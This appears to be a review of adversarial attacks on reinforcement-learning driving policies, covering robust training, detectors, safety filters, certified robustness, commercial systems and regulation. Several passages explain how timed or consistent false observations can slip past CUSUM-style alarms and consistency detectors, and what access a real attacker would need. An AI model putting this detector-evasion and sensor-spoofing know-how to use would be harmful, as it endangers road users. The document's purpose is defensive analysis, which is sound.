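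Other methods lost less speed. IGCARL averaged 12.57 m/s without an attack, about 4% slower than PPO in the same study. In *Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against disturbances to both the observation and the way the environment responds. At an intersection, it crashed in 2% of runs without an attack and 12% with one, and averaged 13.21 m/s in both cases. Their PPO policy was slightly faster, at 13.61 m/s, but its collision rate rose from 20% to 65% under attack. The attacks differ too much between these studies to show which method best balances speed and safety.

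Experiments on simulated walking robots show that defenses differ in how much they reduce normal performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ordinary PPO scored 7,117 without an attack and −660 under the worst attack. A method that only smooths the policy's response to small input changes raised the score under the worst attack to 3,028 but roughly halved the normal score, to 3,632. When Zhang and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training and memory, the policy scored 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the worst one.

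The two constraints on the driving policies also work by smoothing how the policy responds to its input, so a policy that ignored its input would satisfy them perfectly. The driving reward discourages this, but neither left-turn study measures whether the defended car still reacts promptly when an oncoming vehicle really is ten metres closer.

### CARRL under continuous attack

Wei and colleagues also removed the attack budget and let the adversary attack at every step. For comparison, they trained HFRRL (high-frequency robust reinforcement learning), a version of CARRL whose adversary attacks continuously during training, as it does in this test.

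CARRL's collision rate was nevertheless 26.83% lower than HFRRL's, while its success rate was 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, CARRL's share of episodes with neither a crash nor a completed turn must have been about 33 points higher. Much of its safety under continuous attack would then come from failing to complete the turn in time. That is better than a collision, but it would still let an attacker block a junction.

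HFRRL and DARRL crashed more often than CARRL, both without an attack and under the timed attack. Wei and colleagues say the two drove too aggressively and blame the lack of clean experience. Ma and colleagues saw the opposite, excessive caution, so constant interference can evidently distort driving in either direction.

The comparison does not establish that well-timed attacks train policies better than continuous ones, because HFRRL differs from CARRL in two ways. Its adversary does not choose when to attack, and its policy gets no clean data. Attacking continuously in half the training episodes and not at all in the other half would separate the effects of these two differences. Wei and colleagues also do not test CARRL without its second store or without its consistency constraint, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

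### Facing a new adversary

A driving policy trained to withstand one adversary may still be vulnerable to a new one. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gives an example from simulated two-player contests, in which the adversary controls the victim's opponent. Retraining the victim against an adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. New adversaries trained against the retrained victims then won at least as often as the original had before the retraining, using a different trick. Mixing normal opponents into the retraining did not prevent this.

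The remedy is to freeze the finished policy and train new adversaries against it, as Ma and colleagues did in their driving study. Zhang and colleagues went further by attacking each policy with hundreds of adversaries and reporting its lowest score. They also trained 21 policies with each method and published the one with median robustness, which guards against a lucky training run.

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues describe training a new adversary against the finished policy. Fan and colleagues also tested random noise and shifts along the policy's gradient, but both were much milder than the main attack. Even the gradient shifts covered a total distance of at most 0.1, compared with up to 0.25 for the main attack at ε = 0.05.

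Both studies could also miss harmful perturbations because they compute them with BIM, which starts from the true observation and follows the gradient. Training a policy to respond smoothly can make its output almost flat around that observation, leaving BIM little gradient to follow even if a harmful perturbation exists further away. Starting BIM from random points or searching without gradients would be a simple check.

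Researchers have attacked DARRL, but not IGCARL or CARRL, from outside the team that developed it. DARRL did badly, with collision rates of 32% to 65% at ε of 0.03 and above, though the Beijing Jiaotong group used its own versions of DARRL in those tests. The group's later test in CARLA adds little, because Xiong and Chang say they trained every victim on clean observations, so it is unclear whether their DARRL had any adversarial training.

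A different approach avoids training against a particular adversary at all. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, argue that a policy trained against one fixed attack strategy has limited robustness to others. They instead train a network to estimate the worst safety cost that any permitted false observation could lead to:

Q(s, a) = E[ c + γ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where c is the immediate safety cost and Ω(s′) is the set of actions that false observations could make the policy take in the next state. In the left turn, Ω would be a range of accelerations. Their experiments cover general control tasks and not this one, and since the estimate comes from a trained network, it can be too low in situations that training rarely reached.

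## Detection, safety checks and provable limits while driving

Adversarial training prepares a policy for attacks like those it was trained on. Other protections work while the car drives and do not require earlier exposure to the attack. A detector raises an alarm when incoming data look wrong, and a safety filter blocks dangerous commands. Adding random noise to the observations makes it possible to prove a limit on the harm that false data can do.

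### Flagging unusual inputs

A detector can learn what ordinary driving looks like and flag whatever differs from it. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built such a detector for a PPO policy on a simulated motorway. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chose among five manoeuvres. The attacks acted at every step and were designed to make the policy keep accelerating, keep slowing down or keep switching lanes.

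The detector takes the activations of the policy's two hidden layers, which the network computes anyway, and scores how far they lie from those in normal driving. Pintor and colleagues fitted 11 standard anomaly-detection methods to 500 samples of normal driving, with no examples of attacks, and tested them on single time steps. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked step scores as more unusual than a random normal one. Eight methods reached 1.00 for all three attacks, and the weakest reached 0.90.

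These results are for very large perturbations, with a Euclidean size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 3.0. In the left-turn test, an attack with ε = 0.05 has a Euclidean size of at most 0.05 × √26 ≈ 0.25, about a twelfth of that. The comparison is rough because the two policies have different inputs, but near-perfect detection at 3.0 is weak evidence that the timed attacks would be detected.

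Pintor and colleagues also tested whether the detector prevents crashes. They set one method to give false alarms on 10% of normal samples, ended the episode at the first alarm and assumed the car then stopped safely in an emergency lane. They report that this prevented the crashes caused by the attacks. But if false alarms at different steps were independent, a normal 40-step drive would have only about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of finishing without one. False alarms may therefore have prevented some of the crashes, and they do not report how many normal drives the detector would interrupt.

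The attacks also targeted only the policy. An adversary that knew about the detector could search for perturbations that change the action but keep the activations close to normal.

### Comparing observations with a forecast

Another kind of detector predicts the next observation from earlier ones and measures the error. In the earlier example, a car approaches at 15 m/s and is reported at 75, 70 and 45 metres because the adversary added ten metres to the second distance. The detector predicts 60 and receives 70, then predicts 55 and receives 45, so one false observation causes two errors of ten metres.

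Ordinary driving cannot explain an error that large. If the oncoming car brakes at 7.6 m/s² for one second, it ends up only 3.8 metres from where the detector predicted. Real braking could explain an error of two metres, which is equivalent to ε = 0.01 if the distance input runs from 0 to 1 over 200 metres.

The left-turn observation format would cause false alarms, however, because the front-left distance can jump when a different car becomes the nearest. A practical detector would have to track individual vehicles.

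*AD²* (2026) compares successive sets of images from three cameras in CARLA, recorded 20 times a second, and classifies the later set as clean or as one of three attacks. Its data include changes from clean to attacked images and back, as happens when a timed attack starts and ends. In one comparison, data from an attack that blurs the image were distinct from clean data, but data from the other two attacks overlapped with clean data.

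### Are fewer attacks harder to detect?

Fan and colleagues call their attack in *Less is More* stealthy, arguing that frequent attacks are easier to detect, but they did not test this with a detector. They measured success, collisions, speed, reward, the number of attacks and attack efficiency. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues compared collision rate, attack efficiency and training stability, while Xiong and Chang reported collisions and the number of attacks. The claim that these timed attacks are stealthy is untested.

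Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define detectability by how much the whole sequence of observations differs from normal. The best possible detector adds up the evidence from each step,

Σₜ log( P_attack(oₜ) / P_normal(oₜ) ),

where each probability takes the earlier observations and actions into account. If all false observations were equally odd, 17 would give more evidence than three, as Fan and colleagues assume. But a single physically impossible observation could be enough.

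An attack can also be frequent yet undetectable. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, a system starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The adversary always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time. This deceives the victim in two-thirds of cases, but the victim still observes A one-third of the time, as it would without an attack, so no detector can do better than guessing.

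The type of alarm matters too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested two alarms that look for abnormal changes between successive images. One requires three suspicious steps in a row. The other, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up small deviations. In its usual form, with their settings, it keeps a score

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 1.5)

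and sounds when S exceeds 3, where zₜ measures how abnormal the latest change is.

Suppose that z is zero in normal driving and 2.5 whenever false data cause a jump. An attack that causes a jump at every step adds 1 to the CUSUM score each time and triggers the alarm at the fourth step. An isolated false observation causes two jumps, so the score rises to 2 and then falls back to zero. An adversary who leaves enough time between attacks can repeat this indefinitely without triggering CUSUM. But a single jump with z = 5 raises the score to 3.5 and triggers it at once. The alarm that needs three suspicious steps would miss even this larger jump if the attack were isolated.

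In the Atari game Freeway, both alarms caught all four noise attacks that could change each pixel by up to 15/255 of the brightness range, but missed two of the three limited to 1/255. They also missed both versions of SHIFT, the attack that Sun and colleagues designed. All these attacks acted at every step, so acting that often was not enough to trigger the alarms. The comparison does not include false-alarm rates.

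SHIFT generates realistic false images, such as a crossing without its pedestrians. One version bases each image on the true history, so an object may vanish abruptly. The other bases them on a consistent false history, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing. This version supplies generated images even at steps where it isn't meant to change the car's action, because a single true image could expose the deception. To evade a detector that checks for consistency, an attacker may therefore have to falsify images continuously instead of only at chosen moments, as in a timed attack.

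Some evidence supports the claim that brief attacks are harder to catch. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, where the adversary interferes with the vehicle's controls, a detector based on prediction errors had a recall of only 13% to 15% for short attacks. If each attacked step had an independent 13% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 34% over three attacked steps and 91% over 17. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes another detection method as less sensitive to infrequent attacks and prone to false alarms in short tasks, which would include a 30-step turn.

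How the adversary computes the perturbation also affects detection. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two detectors on images from three Atari games. The detectors usually caught more than 70% of images altered with FGSM, one of the two methods in *Less is More*, but far fewer of those altered with the study's own attack. On balance, attacking at only a few time steps helps the adversary evade alarms that accumulate evidence, provided that no single false observation is conspicuous. The left-turn attacks do not ensure this, because the bound ε does not require successive observations to be consistent.

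Software can replace each observation with an estimate of the true one instead of sounding an alarm. A defence called DMBP does this with a diffusion model that uses recent observations. Sun and colleagues tested it with a PPO policy on a simulated motorway. A gradient attack cut the average reward from 23.3 to 2.7, and DMBP restored it to 16.8. Against the version of SHIFT with an invented history, the reward with DMBP was only 2.5, because DMBP based its estimates on the false history.

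### Overriding dangerous commands

A safety filter checks each command from the policy against a rule and replaces any command that breaks it. For a left turn, the rule might let the car go only if the oncoming vehicle is at least 3.5 seconds away, which allows three seconds for the turn and a half-second margin. A vehicle 45 metres away at 15 m/s arrives in 3.0 seconds, so the filter would brake the car even if the policy commanded it to accelerate.

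Control barrier functions allow a more gradual response. Engineers choose a function h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and require

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α sets how quickly the car may use up its safety margin, h. As h approaches zero, it must stop falling. The filter then applies the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose.

For a car travelling at speed v towards a stopped vehicle d metres ahead, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking at b = 7.6 m/s²:

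h = d − v²/(2b).

The requirement then becomes

acceleration ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At a speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 20 metres, with α = 0.5 per second, h is 13.4 metres and the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the policy's action would accelerate the car, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead.

Neither rule helps if it uses the same false data as the policy. With ε = 0.05 and the scaling assumed above, the oncoming vehicle can appear to be 55 metres away and travelling at 14.25 m/s. It then appears to be 3.9 seconds from arriving, so the filter allows the turn. If the stopped vehicle appears to be 30 metres away instead of 20, the barrier rule lets the car accelerate at up to 1.3 m/s².

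A filter could assume the largest possible error and treat a reported 55 metres as 45. This would stop the dangerous turn, but the car would also hesitate more when nobody attacks, needing a gap of 65 metres instead of 52.5 to turn in front of traffic at 15 m/s. The protection would fail if the real error exceeded the assumed one.

Braking is not always safe either. In the Cagliari study, the car can stop in an emergency lane, but a car halfway across a junction has nowhere safe to stop. An adversary could also exploit the filter by faking a hazard to make the car stop.

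### Independent sensing

A filter or detector is much harder to deceive if it has its own source of data. Suppose a separate radar measures the distance to the oncoming car and sends it to the filter, bypassing the list of 26 numbers. The adversary can still make the policy command acceleration, but the filter receives the true distance of 45 metres and brakes. Independent measurements also let a GPS rule override some commands in the CARLA patch tests, and helped the modular system's feedback controller resist small steering disturbances.

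Comparing two sensors also limits the size of an undetected error. Real sensors never agree exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. If it is two metres, an adversary that controls one sensor can misreport a distance by about two metres without raising an alarm, which is equivalent to ε = 0.01. Similar checks on all 26 inputs would limit the adversary to an ε at which the SAC policies in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* almost never crashed. The PPO policies still crashed in more than half of episodes, so a fragile policy would also need other protection.

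The benefit depends on how separate the two sources are, because an adversary can alter both together if they pass through the same compromised software. Catching delayed data would take a different check, such as comparing the movement between images with the measured speed. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough and that hardware and the design of the whole system may also have to provide protection.

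### A guarantee for the whole episode

A detector or filter that stops every attack in a test may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proven limit on an attack's effect that holds for every attack up to a given size. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) obtains one by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The noise makes true and slightly falsified observations harder to tell apart, which limits how far an attack can change the probability of any outcome.

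Their bound covers the total perturbation over an episode,

B = √( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ),

where ‖δₜ‖ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation at step t. Take any yes-or-no outcome that the noisy policy achieves with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Under any attack within B, it still achieves that outcome with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

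The proof has to allow for an adversary that watches the episode and adapts. Kumar and colleagues show that such an adversary can do no more damage than the worst it could do by using its whole budget on a single input at the first step. The guarantee is therefore the same however well the adversary times its attacks.

It does favour sparse attacks in another way, because fewer perturbations have a smaller total size. In the left turn with ε = 0.05, one attack has a size of at most about 0.25. The maximum total size grows with the square root of the number of attacks, so it is about 0.44 for three attacks and 1.05 for 17. The next table shows the guaranteed share of collision-free episodes under attack if the noisy policy avoids collisions in 99% of episodes without attacks.

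| Noise σ | Typical noise in distance | One attack | Three attacks | 17 attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 20 m | 41% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40 m | 85% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 100 m | 97% | 93% | 59% |

The second column shows that a useful guarantee against three attacks needs random errors of 40 metres or more, far larger than the adversary's ten. A policy that reacts only to the current observation could hardly judge a gap with so much noise, and might reach the 99% only by refusing to turn. The noise has to be this large because the certificate allows for an adversary that changes all 26 inputs at once. The consistency constraints used in adversarial training don't need this noise, but they provide no guarantee.

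Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and two simple control tasks, but not on driving. In Cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, the method guaranteed a higher average reward under any attack within the bound than undefended policies earned under one practical attack. The guarantees did not extend well to a full-length game of Pong, which suggests that they would be difficult to extend to a long drive too.

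### Guarantees for single actions and total reward

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead bound the perturbation at each step and allow an attack at every one. Their framework provides two kinds of guarantee. The first is a radius around each observation within which no perturbation can change the policy's action. It applies to policies that choose the action with the highest estimated value, after averaging those values over random noise. If the values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are q₁ for the best action and q₂ for the second best, the radius is

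(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ).

With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.15, which is too small to cover a left-turn attack of size 0.25. In Pong, the radius was largest as the ball approached the policy's paddle, so the action was hardest to change when it mattered most. The guarantee does not directly apply to the left-turn policy's continuous acceleration, since almost any perturbation changes the acceleration slightly.

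The second guarantee is a lower bound on total reward. One method adds noise to whole episodes, but Wu and colleagues say its bound does not hold against an adversary that adapts during the episode. Another method searches every action sequence that permitted perturbations could cause and reports the lowest total reward. Its bound covers adaptive adversaries but assumes a deterministic environment and a known starting state, whereas traffic in the left turn arrives at random. The search time can also grow exponentially with episode length, and some searches took four to five days.

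CROP's tests include a simulated motorway, where the policy receives 25 numbers about its own car and nearby cars and chooses among five manoeuvres. Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods over 30 steps, or ten steps for the exhaustive search. The best method depended on the amount of noise. The guaranteed rewards were lower than those measured under a PGD attack, as lower bounds should be, but for two methods the gap was wide when the noise was large.

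The motorway reward combines speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding crashes, so a guaranteed minimum reward does not limit collisions. The left-turn reward has the same problem. A car that travels at 13 m/s and crashes at step 25 earns about 20.7 points, so a guarantee of at least 20 points does not rule out a crash. A guarantee on the average reward is weaker still. If 90% of episodes earn 26 points and 10% end in a crash worth 12, the average is still 24.6.

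Kumar and colleagues' formula can apply directly to collisions, with "no collision" as the yes-or-no outcome. A stationary car could also meet that condition, so a useful certificate for the left turn would have to cover completing the turn without a collision.

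## What the attacks mean for self-driving vehicles on public roads

Most of the policies attacked in simulation are small networks that learned to drive through reinforcement learning alone and control the car directly. Companies with cars on public roads also use reinforcement learning, but mainly to refine much larger models, and at least one company checks each planned movement before the car makes it. An attacker would also usually have far less access to these systems than to the simulated ones.

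### Where commercial systems use reinforcement learning

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes onboard software that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a trajectory for the car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. It does the reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the driving model is rewarded or penalised for its actions.

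A separate layer in the car then checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It acts as a backstop if a trajectory risks a collision. This layer is also based on AI and uses some reinforcement-learning techniques, so it may have weaknesses of its own. In the left-turn tests, the policy's acceleration goes to the car without such a check.

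Tesla told European regulators in *Article 39* that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on eight cameras and a neural network that imitates good human driving. It is a Level 2 system, meaning that a human driver must supervise it at all times. Release notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* mention an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage of training, which used hard cases from customers' cars, such as traffic lights at complex junctions. Version 15 reached early-access users in November 2026. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions for this version, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no starting figure.

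The chip company NVIDIA supplies tools for the same approach. NVIDIA (2026) describes Alpamayo as an open family of models, simulators and datasets for building robotaxis and other Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision under defined conditions. The largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter action-generating model, and NVIDIA refines the combination with reinforcement learning. A companion program, AlpaGym, lets a model learn from the consequences of its own actions in simulation. These are development tools, so they don't show how any particular fleet drives.

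The British company Wayve began closer to the academic experiments. Its first demonstration was a reinforcement-learning system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. A full driving model, however, has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second. The left-turn test involved only 26 numbers.

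Training a driving network without reinforcement learning does not make it immune to these attacks. Researchers first found adversarial perturbations in image classifiers, which had not used reinforcement learning. The attacks need a fixed network whose output depends on its input, and a student model in a car fits that description. Xiong and Chang's timed delays worked best against the policy built on a vision-language model, which is the one most like these newer designs. But the collision rates from SUMO are weak evidence about a commercial car, because they depend on policies that had a short list of inputs, little training and no check on their output.

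### What an attacker would need

The adversary in the left-turn studies has four advantages that would be hard to obtain in a real vehicle.

| In the simulator | In a real vehicle |
|---|---|
| The adversary can change all 26 inputs at once, by any amount up to ε | It would need write access inside the car's software or close control over what several sensors detect |
| It knows what the victim policy would do on correct data | It would have to read the planned action in time or run an accurate copy of the network on the same data |
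| It practises over hundreds or thousands of episodes | It would need a copy of the policy and a realistic simulator |
| The simulator waits while it computes a perturbation | It would have to finish before the car processes the next observation |

Waymo's perception software produces a compact description of objects and their properties, similar to the list of 26 numbers. It also passes on embeddings, long arrays of numbers in which the network stores richer detail. If an attacker altered only the object description, the embeddings would still reflect the true scene, and the planner would receive conflicting information. The SUMO tests cannot show whether the planner would then brake, carry on or behave erratically.

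If a car processes ten observations a second, an attacker has 0.1 seconds to read the intended action and compute a perturbation. The basic iterative method with 50 iterations needs 50 gradient computations, which are very fast on a small network. If one pass through a large network took 0.05 seconds, 50 passes would take at least 2.5 seconds, in which time a car at 15 m/s would travel 37.5 metres. An attacker could save time by using a single gradient step, or by preparing perturbations in advance as Mo and colleagues did, but would lose some control over the resulting action. An attacker could also replay old sensor data, which takes almost no computation.

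Training the attack is a bigger obstacle. The adversaries in *Sharpening the Spear* trained for 512,000 steps, or at least 17,000 left turns, and learned only from crashes. Nobody could train this way on a road. An attacker with a stolen copy of the software could train in a simulator, but Waymo continually retrains its models, and an attack tuned to one version might work less well on the next.

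Open models make this step easier because anyone can practise against a published model such as Alpamayo 2 Super, including security researchers and manufacturers who want to find its weaknesses first. A carmaker would probably train the model further or distil it into a smaller network before using it in a vehicle. Perturbations developed on the published model might not work on the modified one.

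The adversary also has to recognise the critical moment. An outside attacker would need a separate view of the traffic to do this. Without such a view, Wu and colleagues' steering adversary could not learn its attack from the ordinary reward.

### Attacks on real sensors and vehicles

Security researchers have shown that parts of such an attack are possible on real hardware. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues studied false laser returns that make a lidar sensor detect an obstacle where there is none. In simulations with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, they found that a phantom obstacle could make a moving car brake hard or keep a waiting car from setting off.

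Hiding a real vehicle from a car's lidar would be closer to the danger in the left turn. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested spoofing on nine lidar models and several object detectors. Newer sensors have features that interfere with older spoofing methods, but the researchers found a way to remove objects that still worked on some of these sensors. An attacker beside a junction would not need a learned trigger to find a dangerous place, although timing would still matter. Spoofing adds or removes points in one sensor's data, which is much less precise than setting 26 numbers exactly. A car that also has radar and cameras may still detect the hidden vehicle.

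Researchers have also broken into vehicles' internal networks. In the best-known case, in 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of some functions of a Jeep Cherokee, including its transmission and, at low speed, its brakes. They did this by sending commands to the car's components; the Jeep had no driving policy to deceive. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

No investigator appears to have publicly attributed a road crash to a timed attack on a driving policy. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, since crash reports may not contain the data needed to identify such an attack. In the United States, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving automated and Level 2 systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue this reporting programme with fewer requirements.

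A false observation could also mislead an investigation. If a car's recorder stores only the data that the planner received, investigators will see a wide gap in traffic and a reasonable decision to turn. They would need the raw sensor data, or data from a sensor the attacker did not control, to discover that the gap did not exist.

### The dispute over realism

The Beijing Jiaotong researchers treat these weaknesses as an obstacle to putting learned driving policies on the road. Waymo has nevertheless driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and in 2025 it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That is strong evidence that a system with learned components can drive safely in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether the system can withstand attacks, because a weakness may cause no crashes until someone exploits it.

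Tests of normal driving have the same limit, no matter how many are run. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities. If the tests were independent and representative, the true rate of such events in that kind of driving would very likely be below about one in 77,000 scenarios. That estimate would not cover attacks, because an adversary looks for a rare combination of traffic and false data that the tests never produced.

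Critics can object that an intruder able to rewrite the planner's inputs could probably command the car directly, and so would not need to compute a perturbation. The experiments in *Less is More* lend this some support, since overwriting the victim policy's action caused about as many collisions as falsifying its observations and required no gradients.

The objection is weaker when an intruder has only partial access. A carmaker can isolate the brakes and steering from the computer that processes sensor data, so that an intruder in that computer cannot send commands to them. The intruder could then influence the car only by falsifying the data. The planner would also issue the dangerous command itself, so a security check of the command's source would find nothing wrong.

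Interference from outside the car needs even less access, as researchers often point out in reply, but it also gives the attacker less control. The highest collision rates in SUMO come from attacks with the most control. The traffic-light attack by Saleh and colleagues, for example, lost more than three-quarters of its effect when they restricted what it could falsify. These results therefore don't justify expecting a lidar spoofer, which needs little access, to reach the 90% collision rate of a computed perturbation.

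The same failures might also happen by accident. Sensors drop frames and computers fall behind, sometimes just as a car is crossing a junction. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of its driving software mention better handling of "temporary system degradations", which Electrek takes to mean brief camera or computing problems. The software now keeps control and recovers in more of these cases instead of handing over to the driver. That is convenient on an open road, but it makes the policy's response to missing or outdated data more important at critical moments.

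In a large fleet, one-step faults could often coincide with critical moments. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 steps, one step in 100 is critical, and the two are independent. A fault then falls on a critical step once in a million steps, or about every 28 hours at ten steps a second. A fleet that covers a million miles a week at an average of 20 mph drives for 50,000 hours, so this would happen about 1,800 times a week. These numbers are invented, and faults may not be independent of danger. For example, a crowded junction gives the computer more to process, which could make delays more likely at critical moments.

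Almost all of those coincidences would do no harm. An accidental error rarely pushes the action in the worst direction, and the policy often has time to correct a single wrong step. For example, randomly delaying a single input did not measurably raise the PPO policy's collision rate in Xiong and Chang's tests. A collision rate under attack therefore greatly overstates the risk from ordinary faults, but it does show where to look for the few that could be serious.

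Manufacturers already have many of the tools for such a search. Waymo, for instance, can replay events in its simulator with different driving actions to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding (Waymo, 2026). A manufacturer could use the same kind of replay to add a half-second camera delay at each point of a left turn and record which delays end in a collision. This would test the whole system, including the layer that checks trajectories, and the results would apply whether an attacker or a fault caused the delay.

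### What the rules require

No current regulation appears to require a test that introduces false or delayed data at selected moments. Several rules require manufacturers to address parts of the problem, but mostly let them choose the tests.

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers seeking approval for a new type of vehicle to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks, assess the threats to that vehicle, and test whether its protections work. The duty extends to vehicles still on the road after production ends. A regulator applying this rule would naturally ask how an intruder could reach the planner's inputs. A manufacturer could argue that blocking this access makes it unnecessary to answer the separate question of whether the driving policy would crash after one false observation.

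The first global rules for fully automated driving followed in June 2026, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after sale and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data. The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which serve countries with different approval systems.

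Both rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the vehicle is safe. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world tests as sources of this evidence. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained while the rules were still in draft that the rules depend more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority could therefore ask a manufacturer for evidence on timed disturbances, but the manufacturer has no standard test to pass.

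Experts are still working out which cybersecurity problems manufacturers must report. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any identified cybersecurity threat to such an ECU (electronic control unit, one of the car's computers). That could include failed attacks. The proposal would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the automated system's control channel. It is unclear whether deceiving a sensor from the roadside, without accessing any of the car's computers, would count as a threat to an ECU.

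Two international standards deal with the driving system's own shortcomings. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a camera. It excludes cyberattacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety risks from errors and inadequate outputs in a vehicle's AI components. The policy's response to a badly timed error matters for both security and safety, but teams working on either may overlook it. A security team may stop once it has blocked the intruder, while a safety team may test only errors that occur naturally.

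National and regional measures differ mainly in how much they require before a car goes on the road:

- **United States:** Federal law does not require government approval of a vehicle before sale. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation in January to help decide how it might relate to future US rules. In July it began updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases and advanced testing methods, but none is specifically about cybersecurity.
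- **European Union:** Type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in relevant scenarios throughout its life. Tesla is seeking exemptions from a different rule, UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, which it considers incompatible with a system based on probabilistic optimisation. The eight studies in its submission cover subjects such as collisions, lane changes and driver fatigue, and none measures the effect of falsified sensor data.
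- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers. The government brought pilots of self-driving vehicles forward to spring 2026, according to a statement by the transport secretary published by the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering.
- **China:** A mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China is also preparing a national regulation on automated driving that follows the UN text but adds more detailed provisions, as its representative told UNECE.

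Work on the next version of the UN rules has begun. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. Its concerns include how hard it is to reproduce a failure and to find its cause after a crash. The European Commission presented possible warning indicators based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. Testers could use measures like these to time a disturbance, if they calculate them from the vehicles' true positions and not from the data under attack.

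As an alternative to a standard test, the Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies collect data, develop and verify models, and control changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, part of its appeal is that regulators would not need product-specific AI tests or have to reapprove the model after each update. Timed attacks create a difficulty for both approaches. An update can change which false observations cause a crash, so a test result may soon be out of date. Companies could also easily train a policy to withstand a published set of disturbances, and that policy could still fail against a new adversary.
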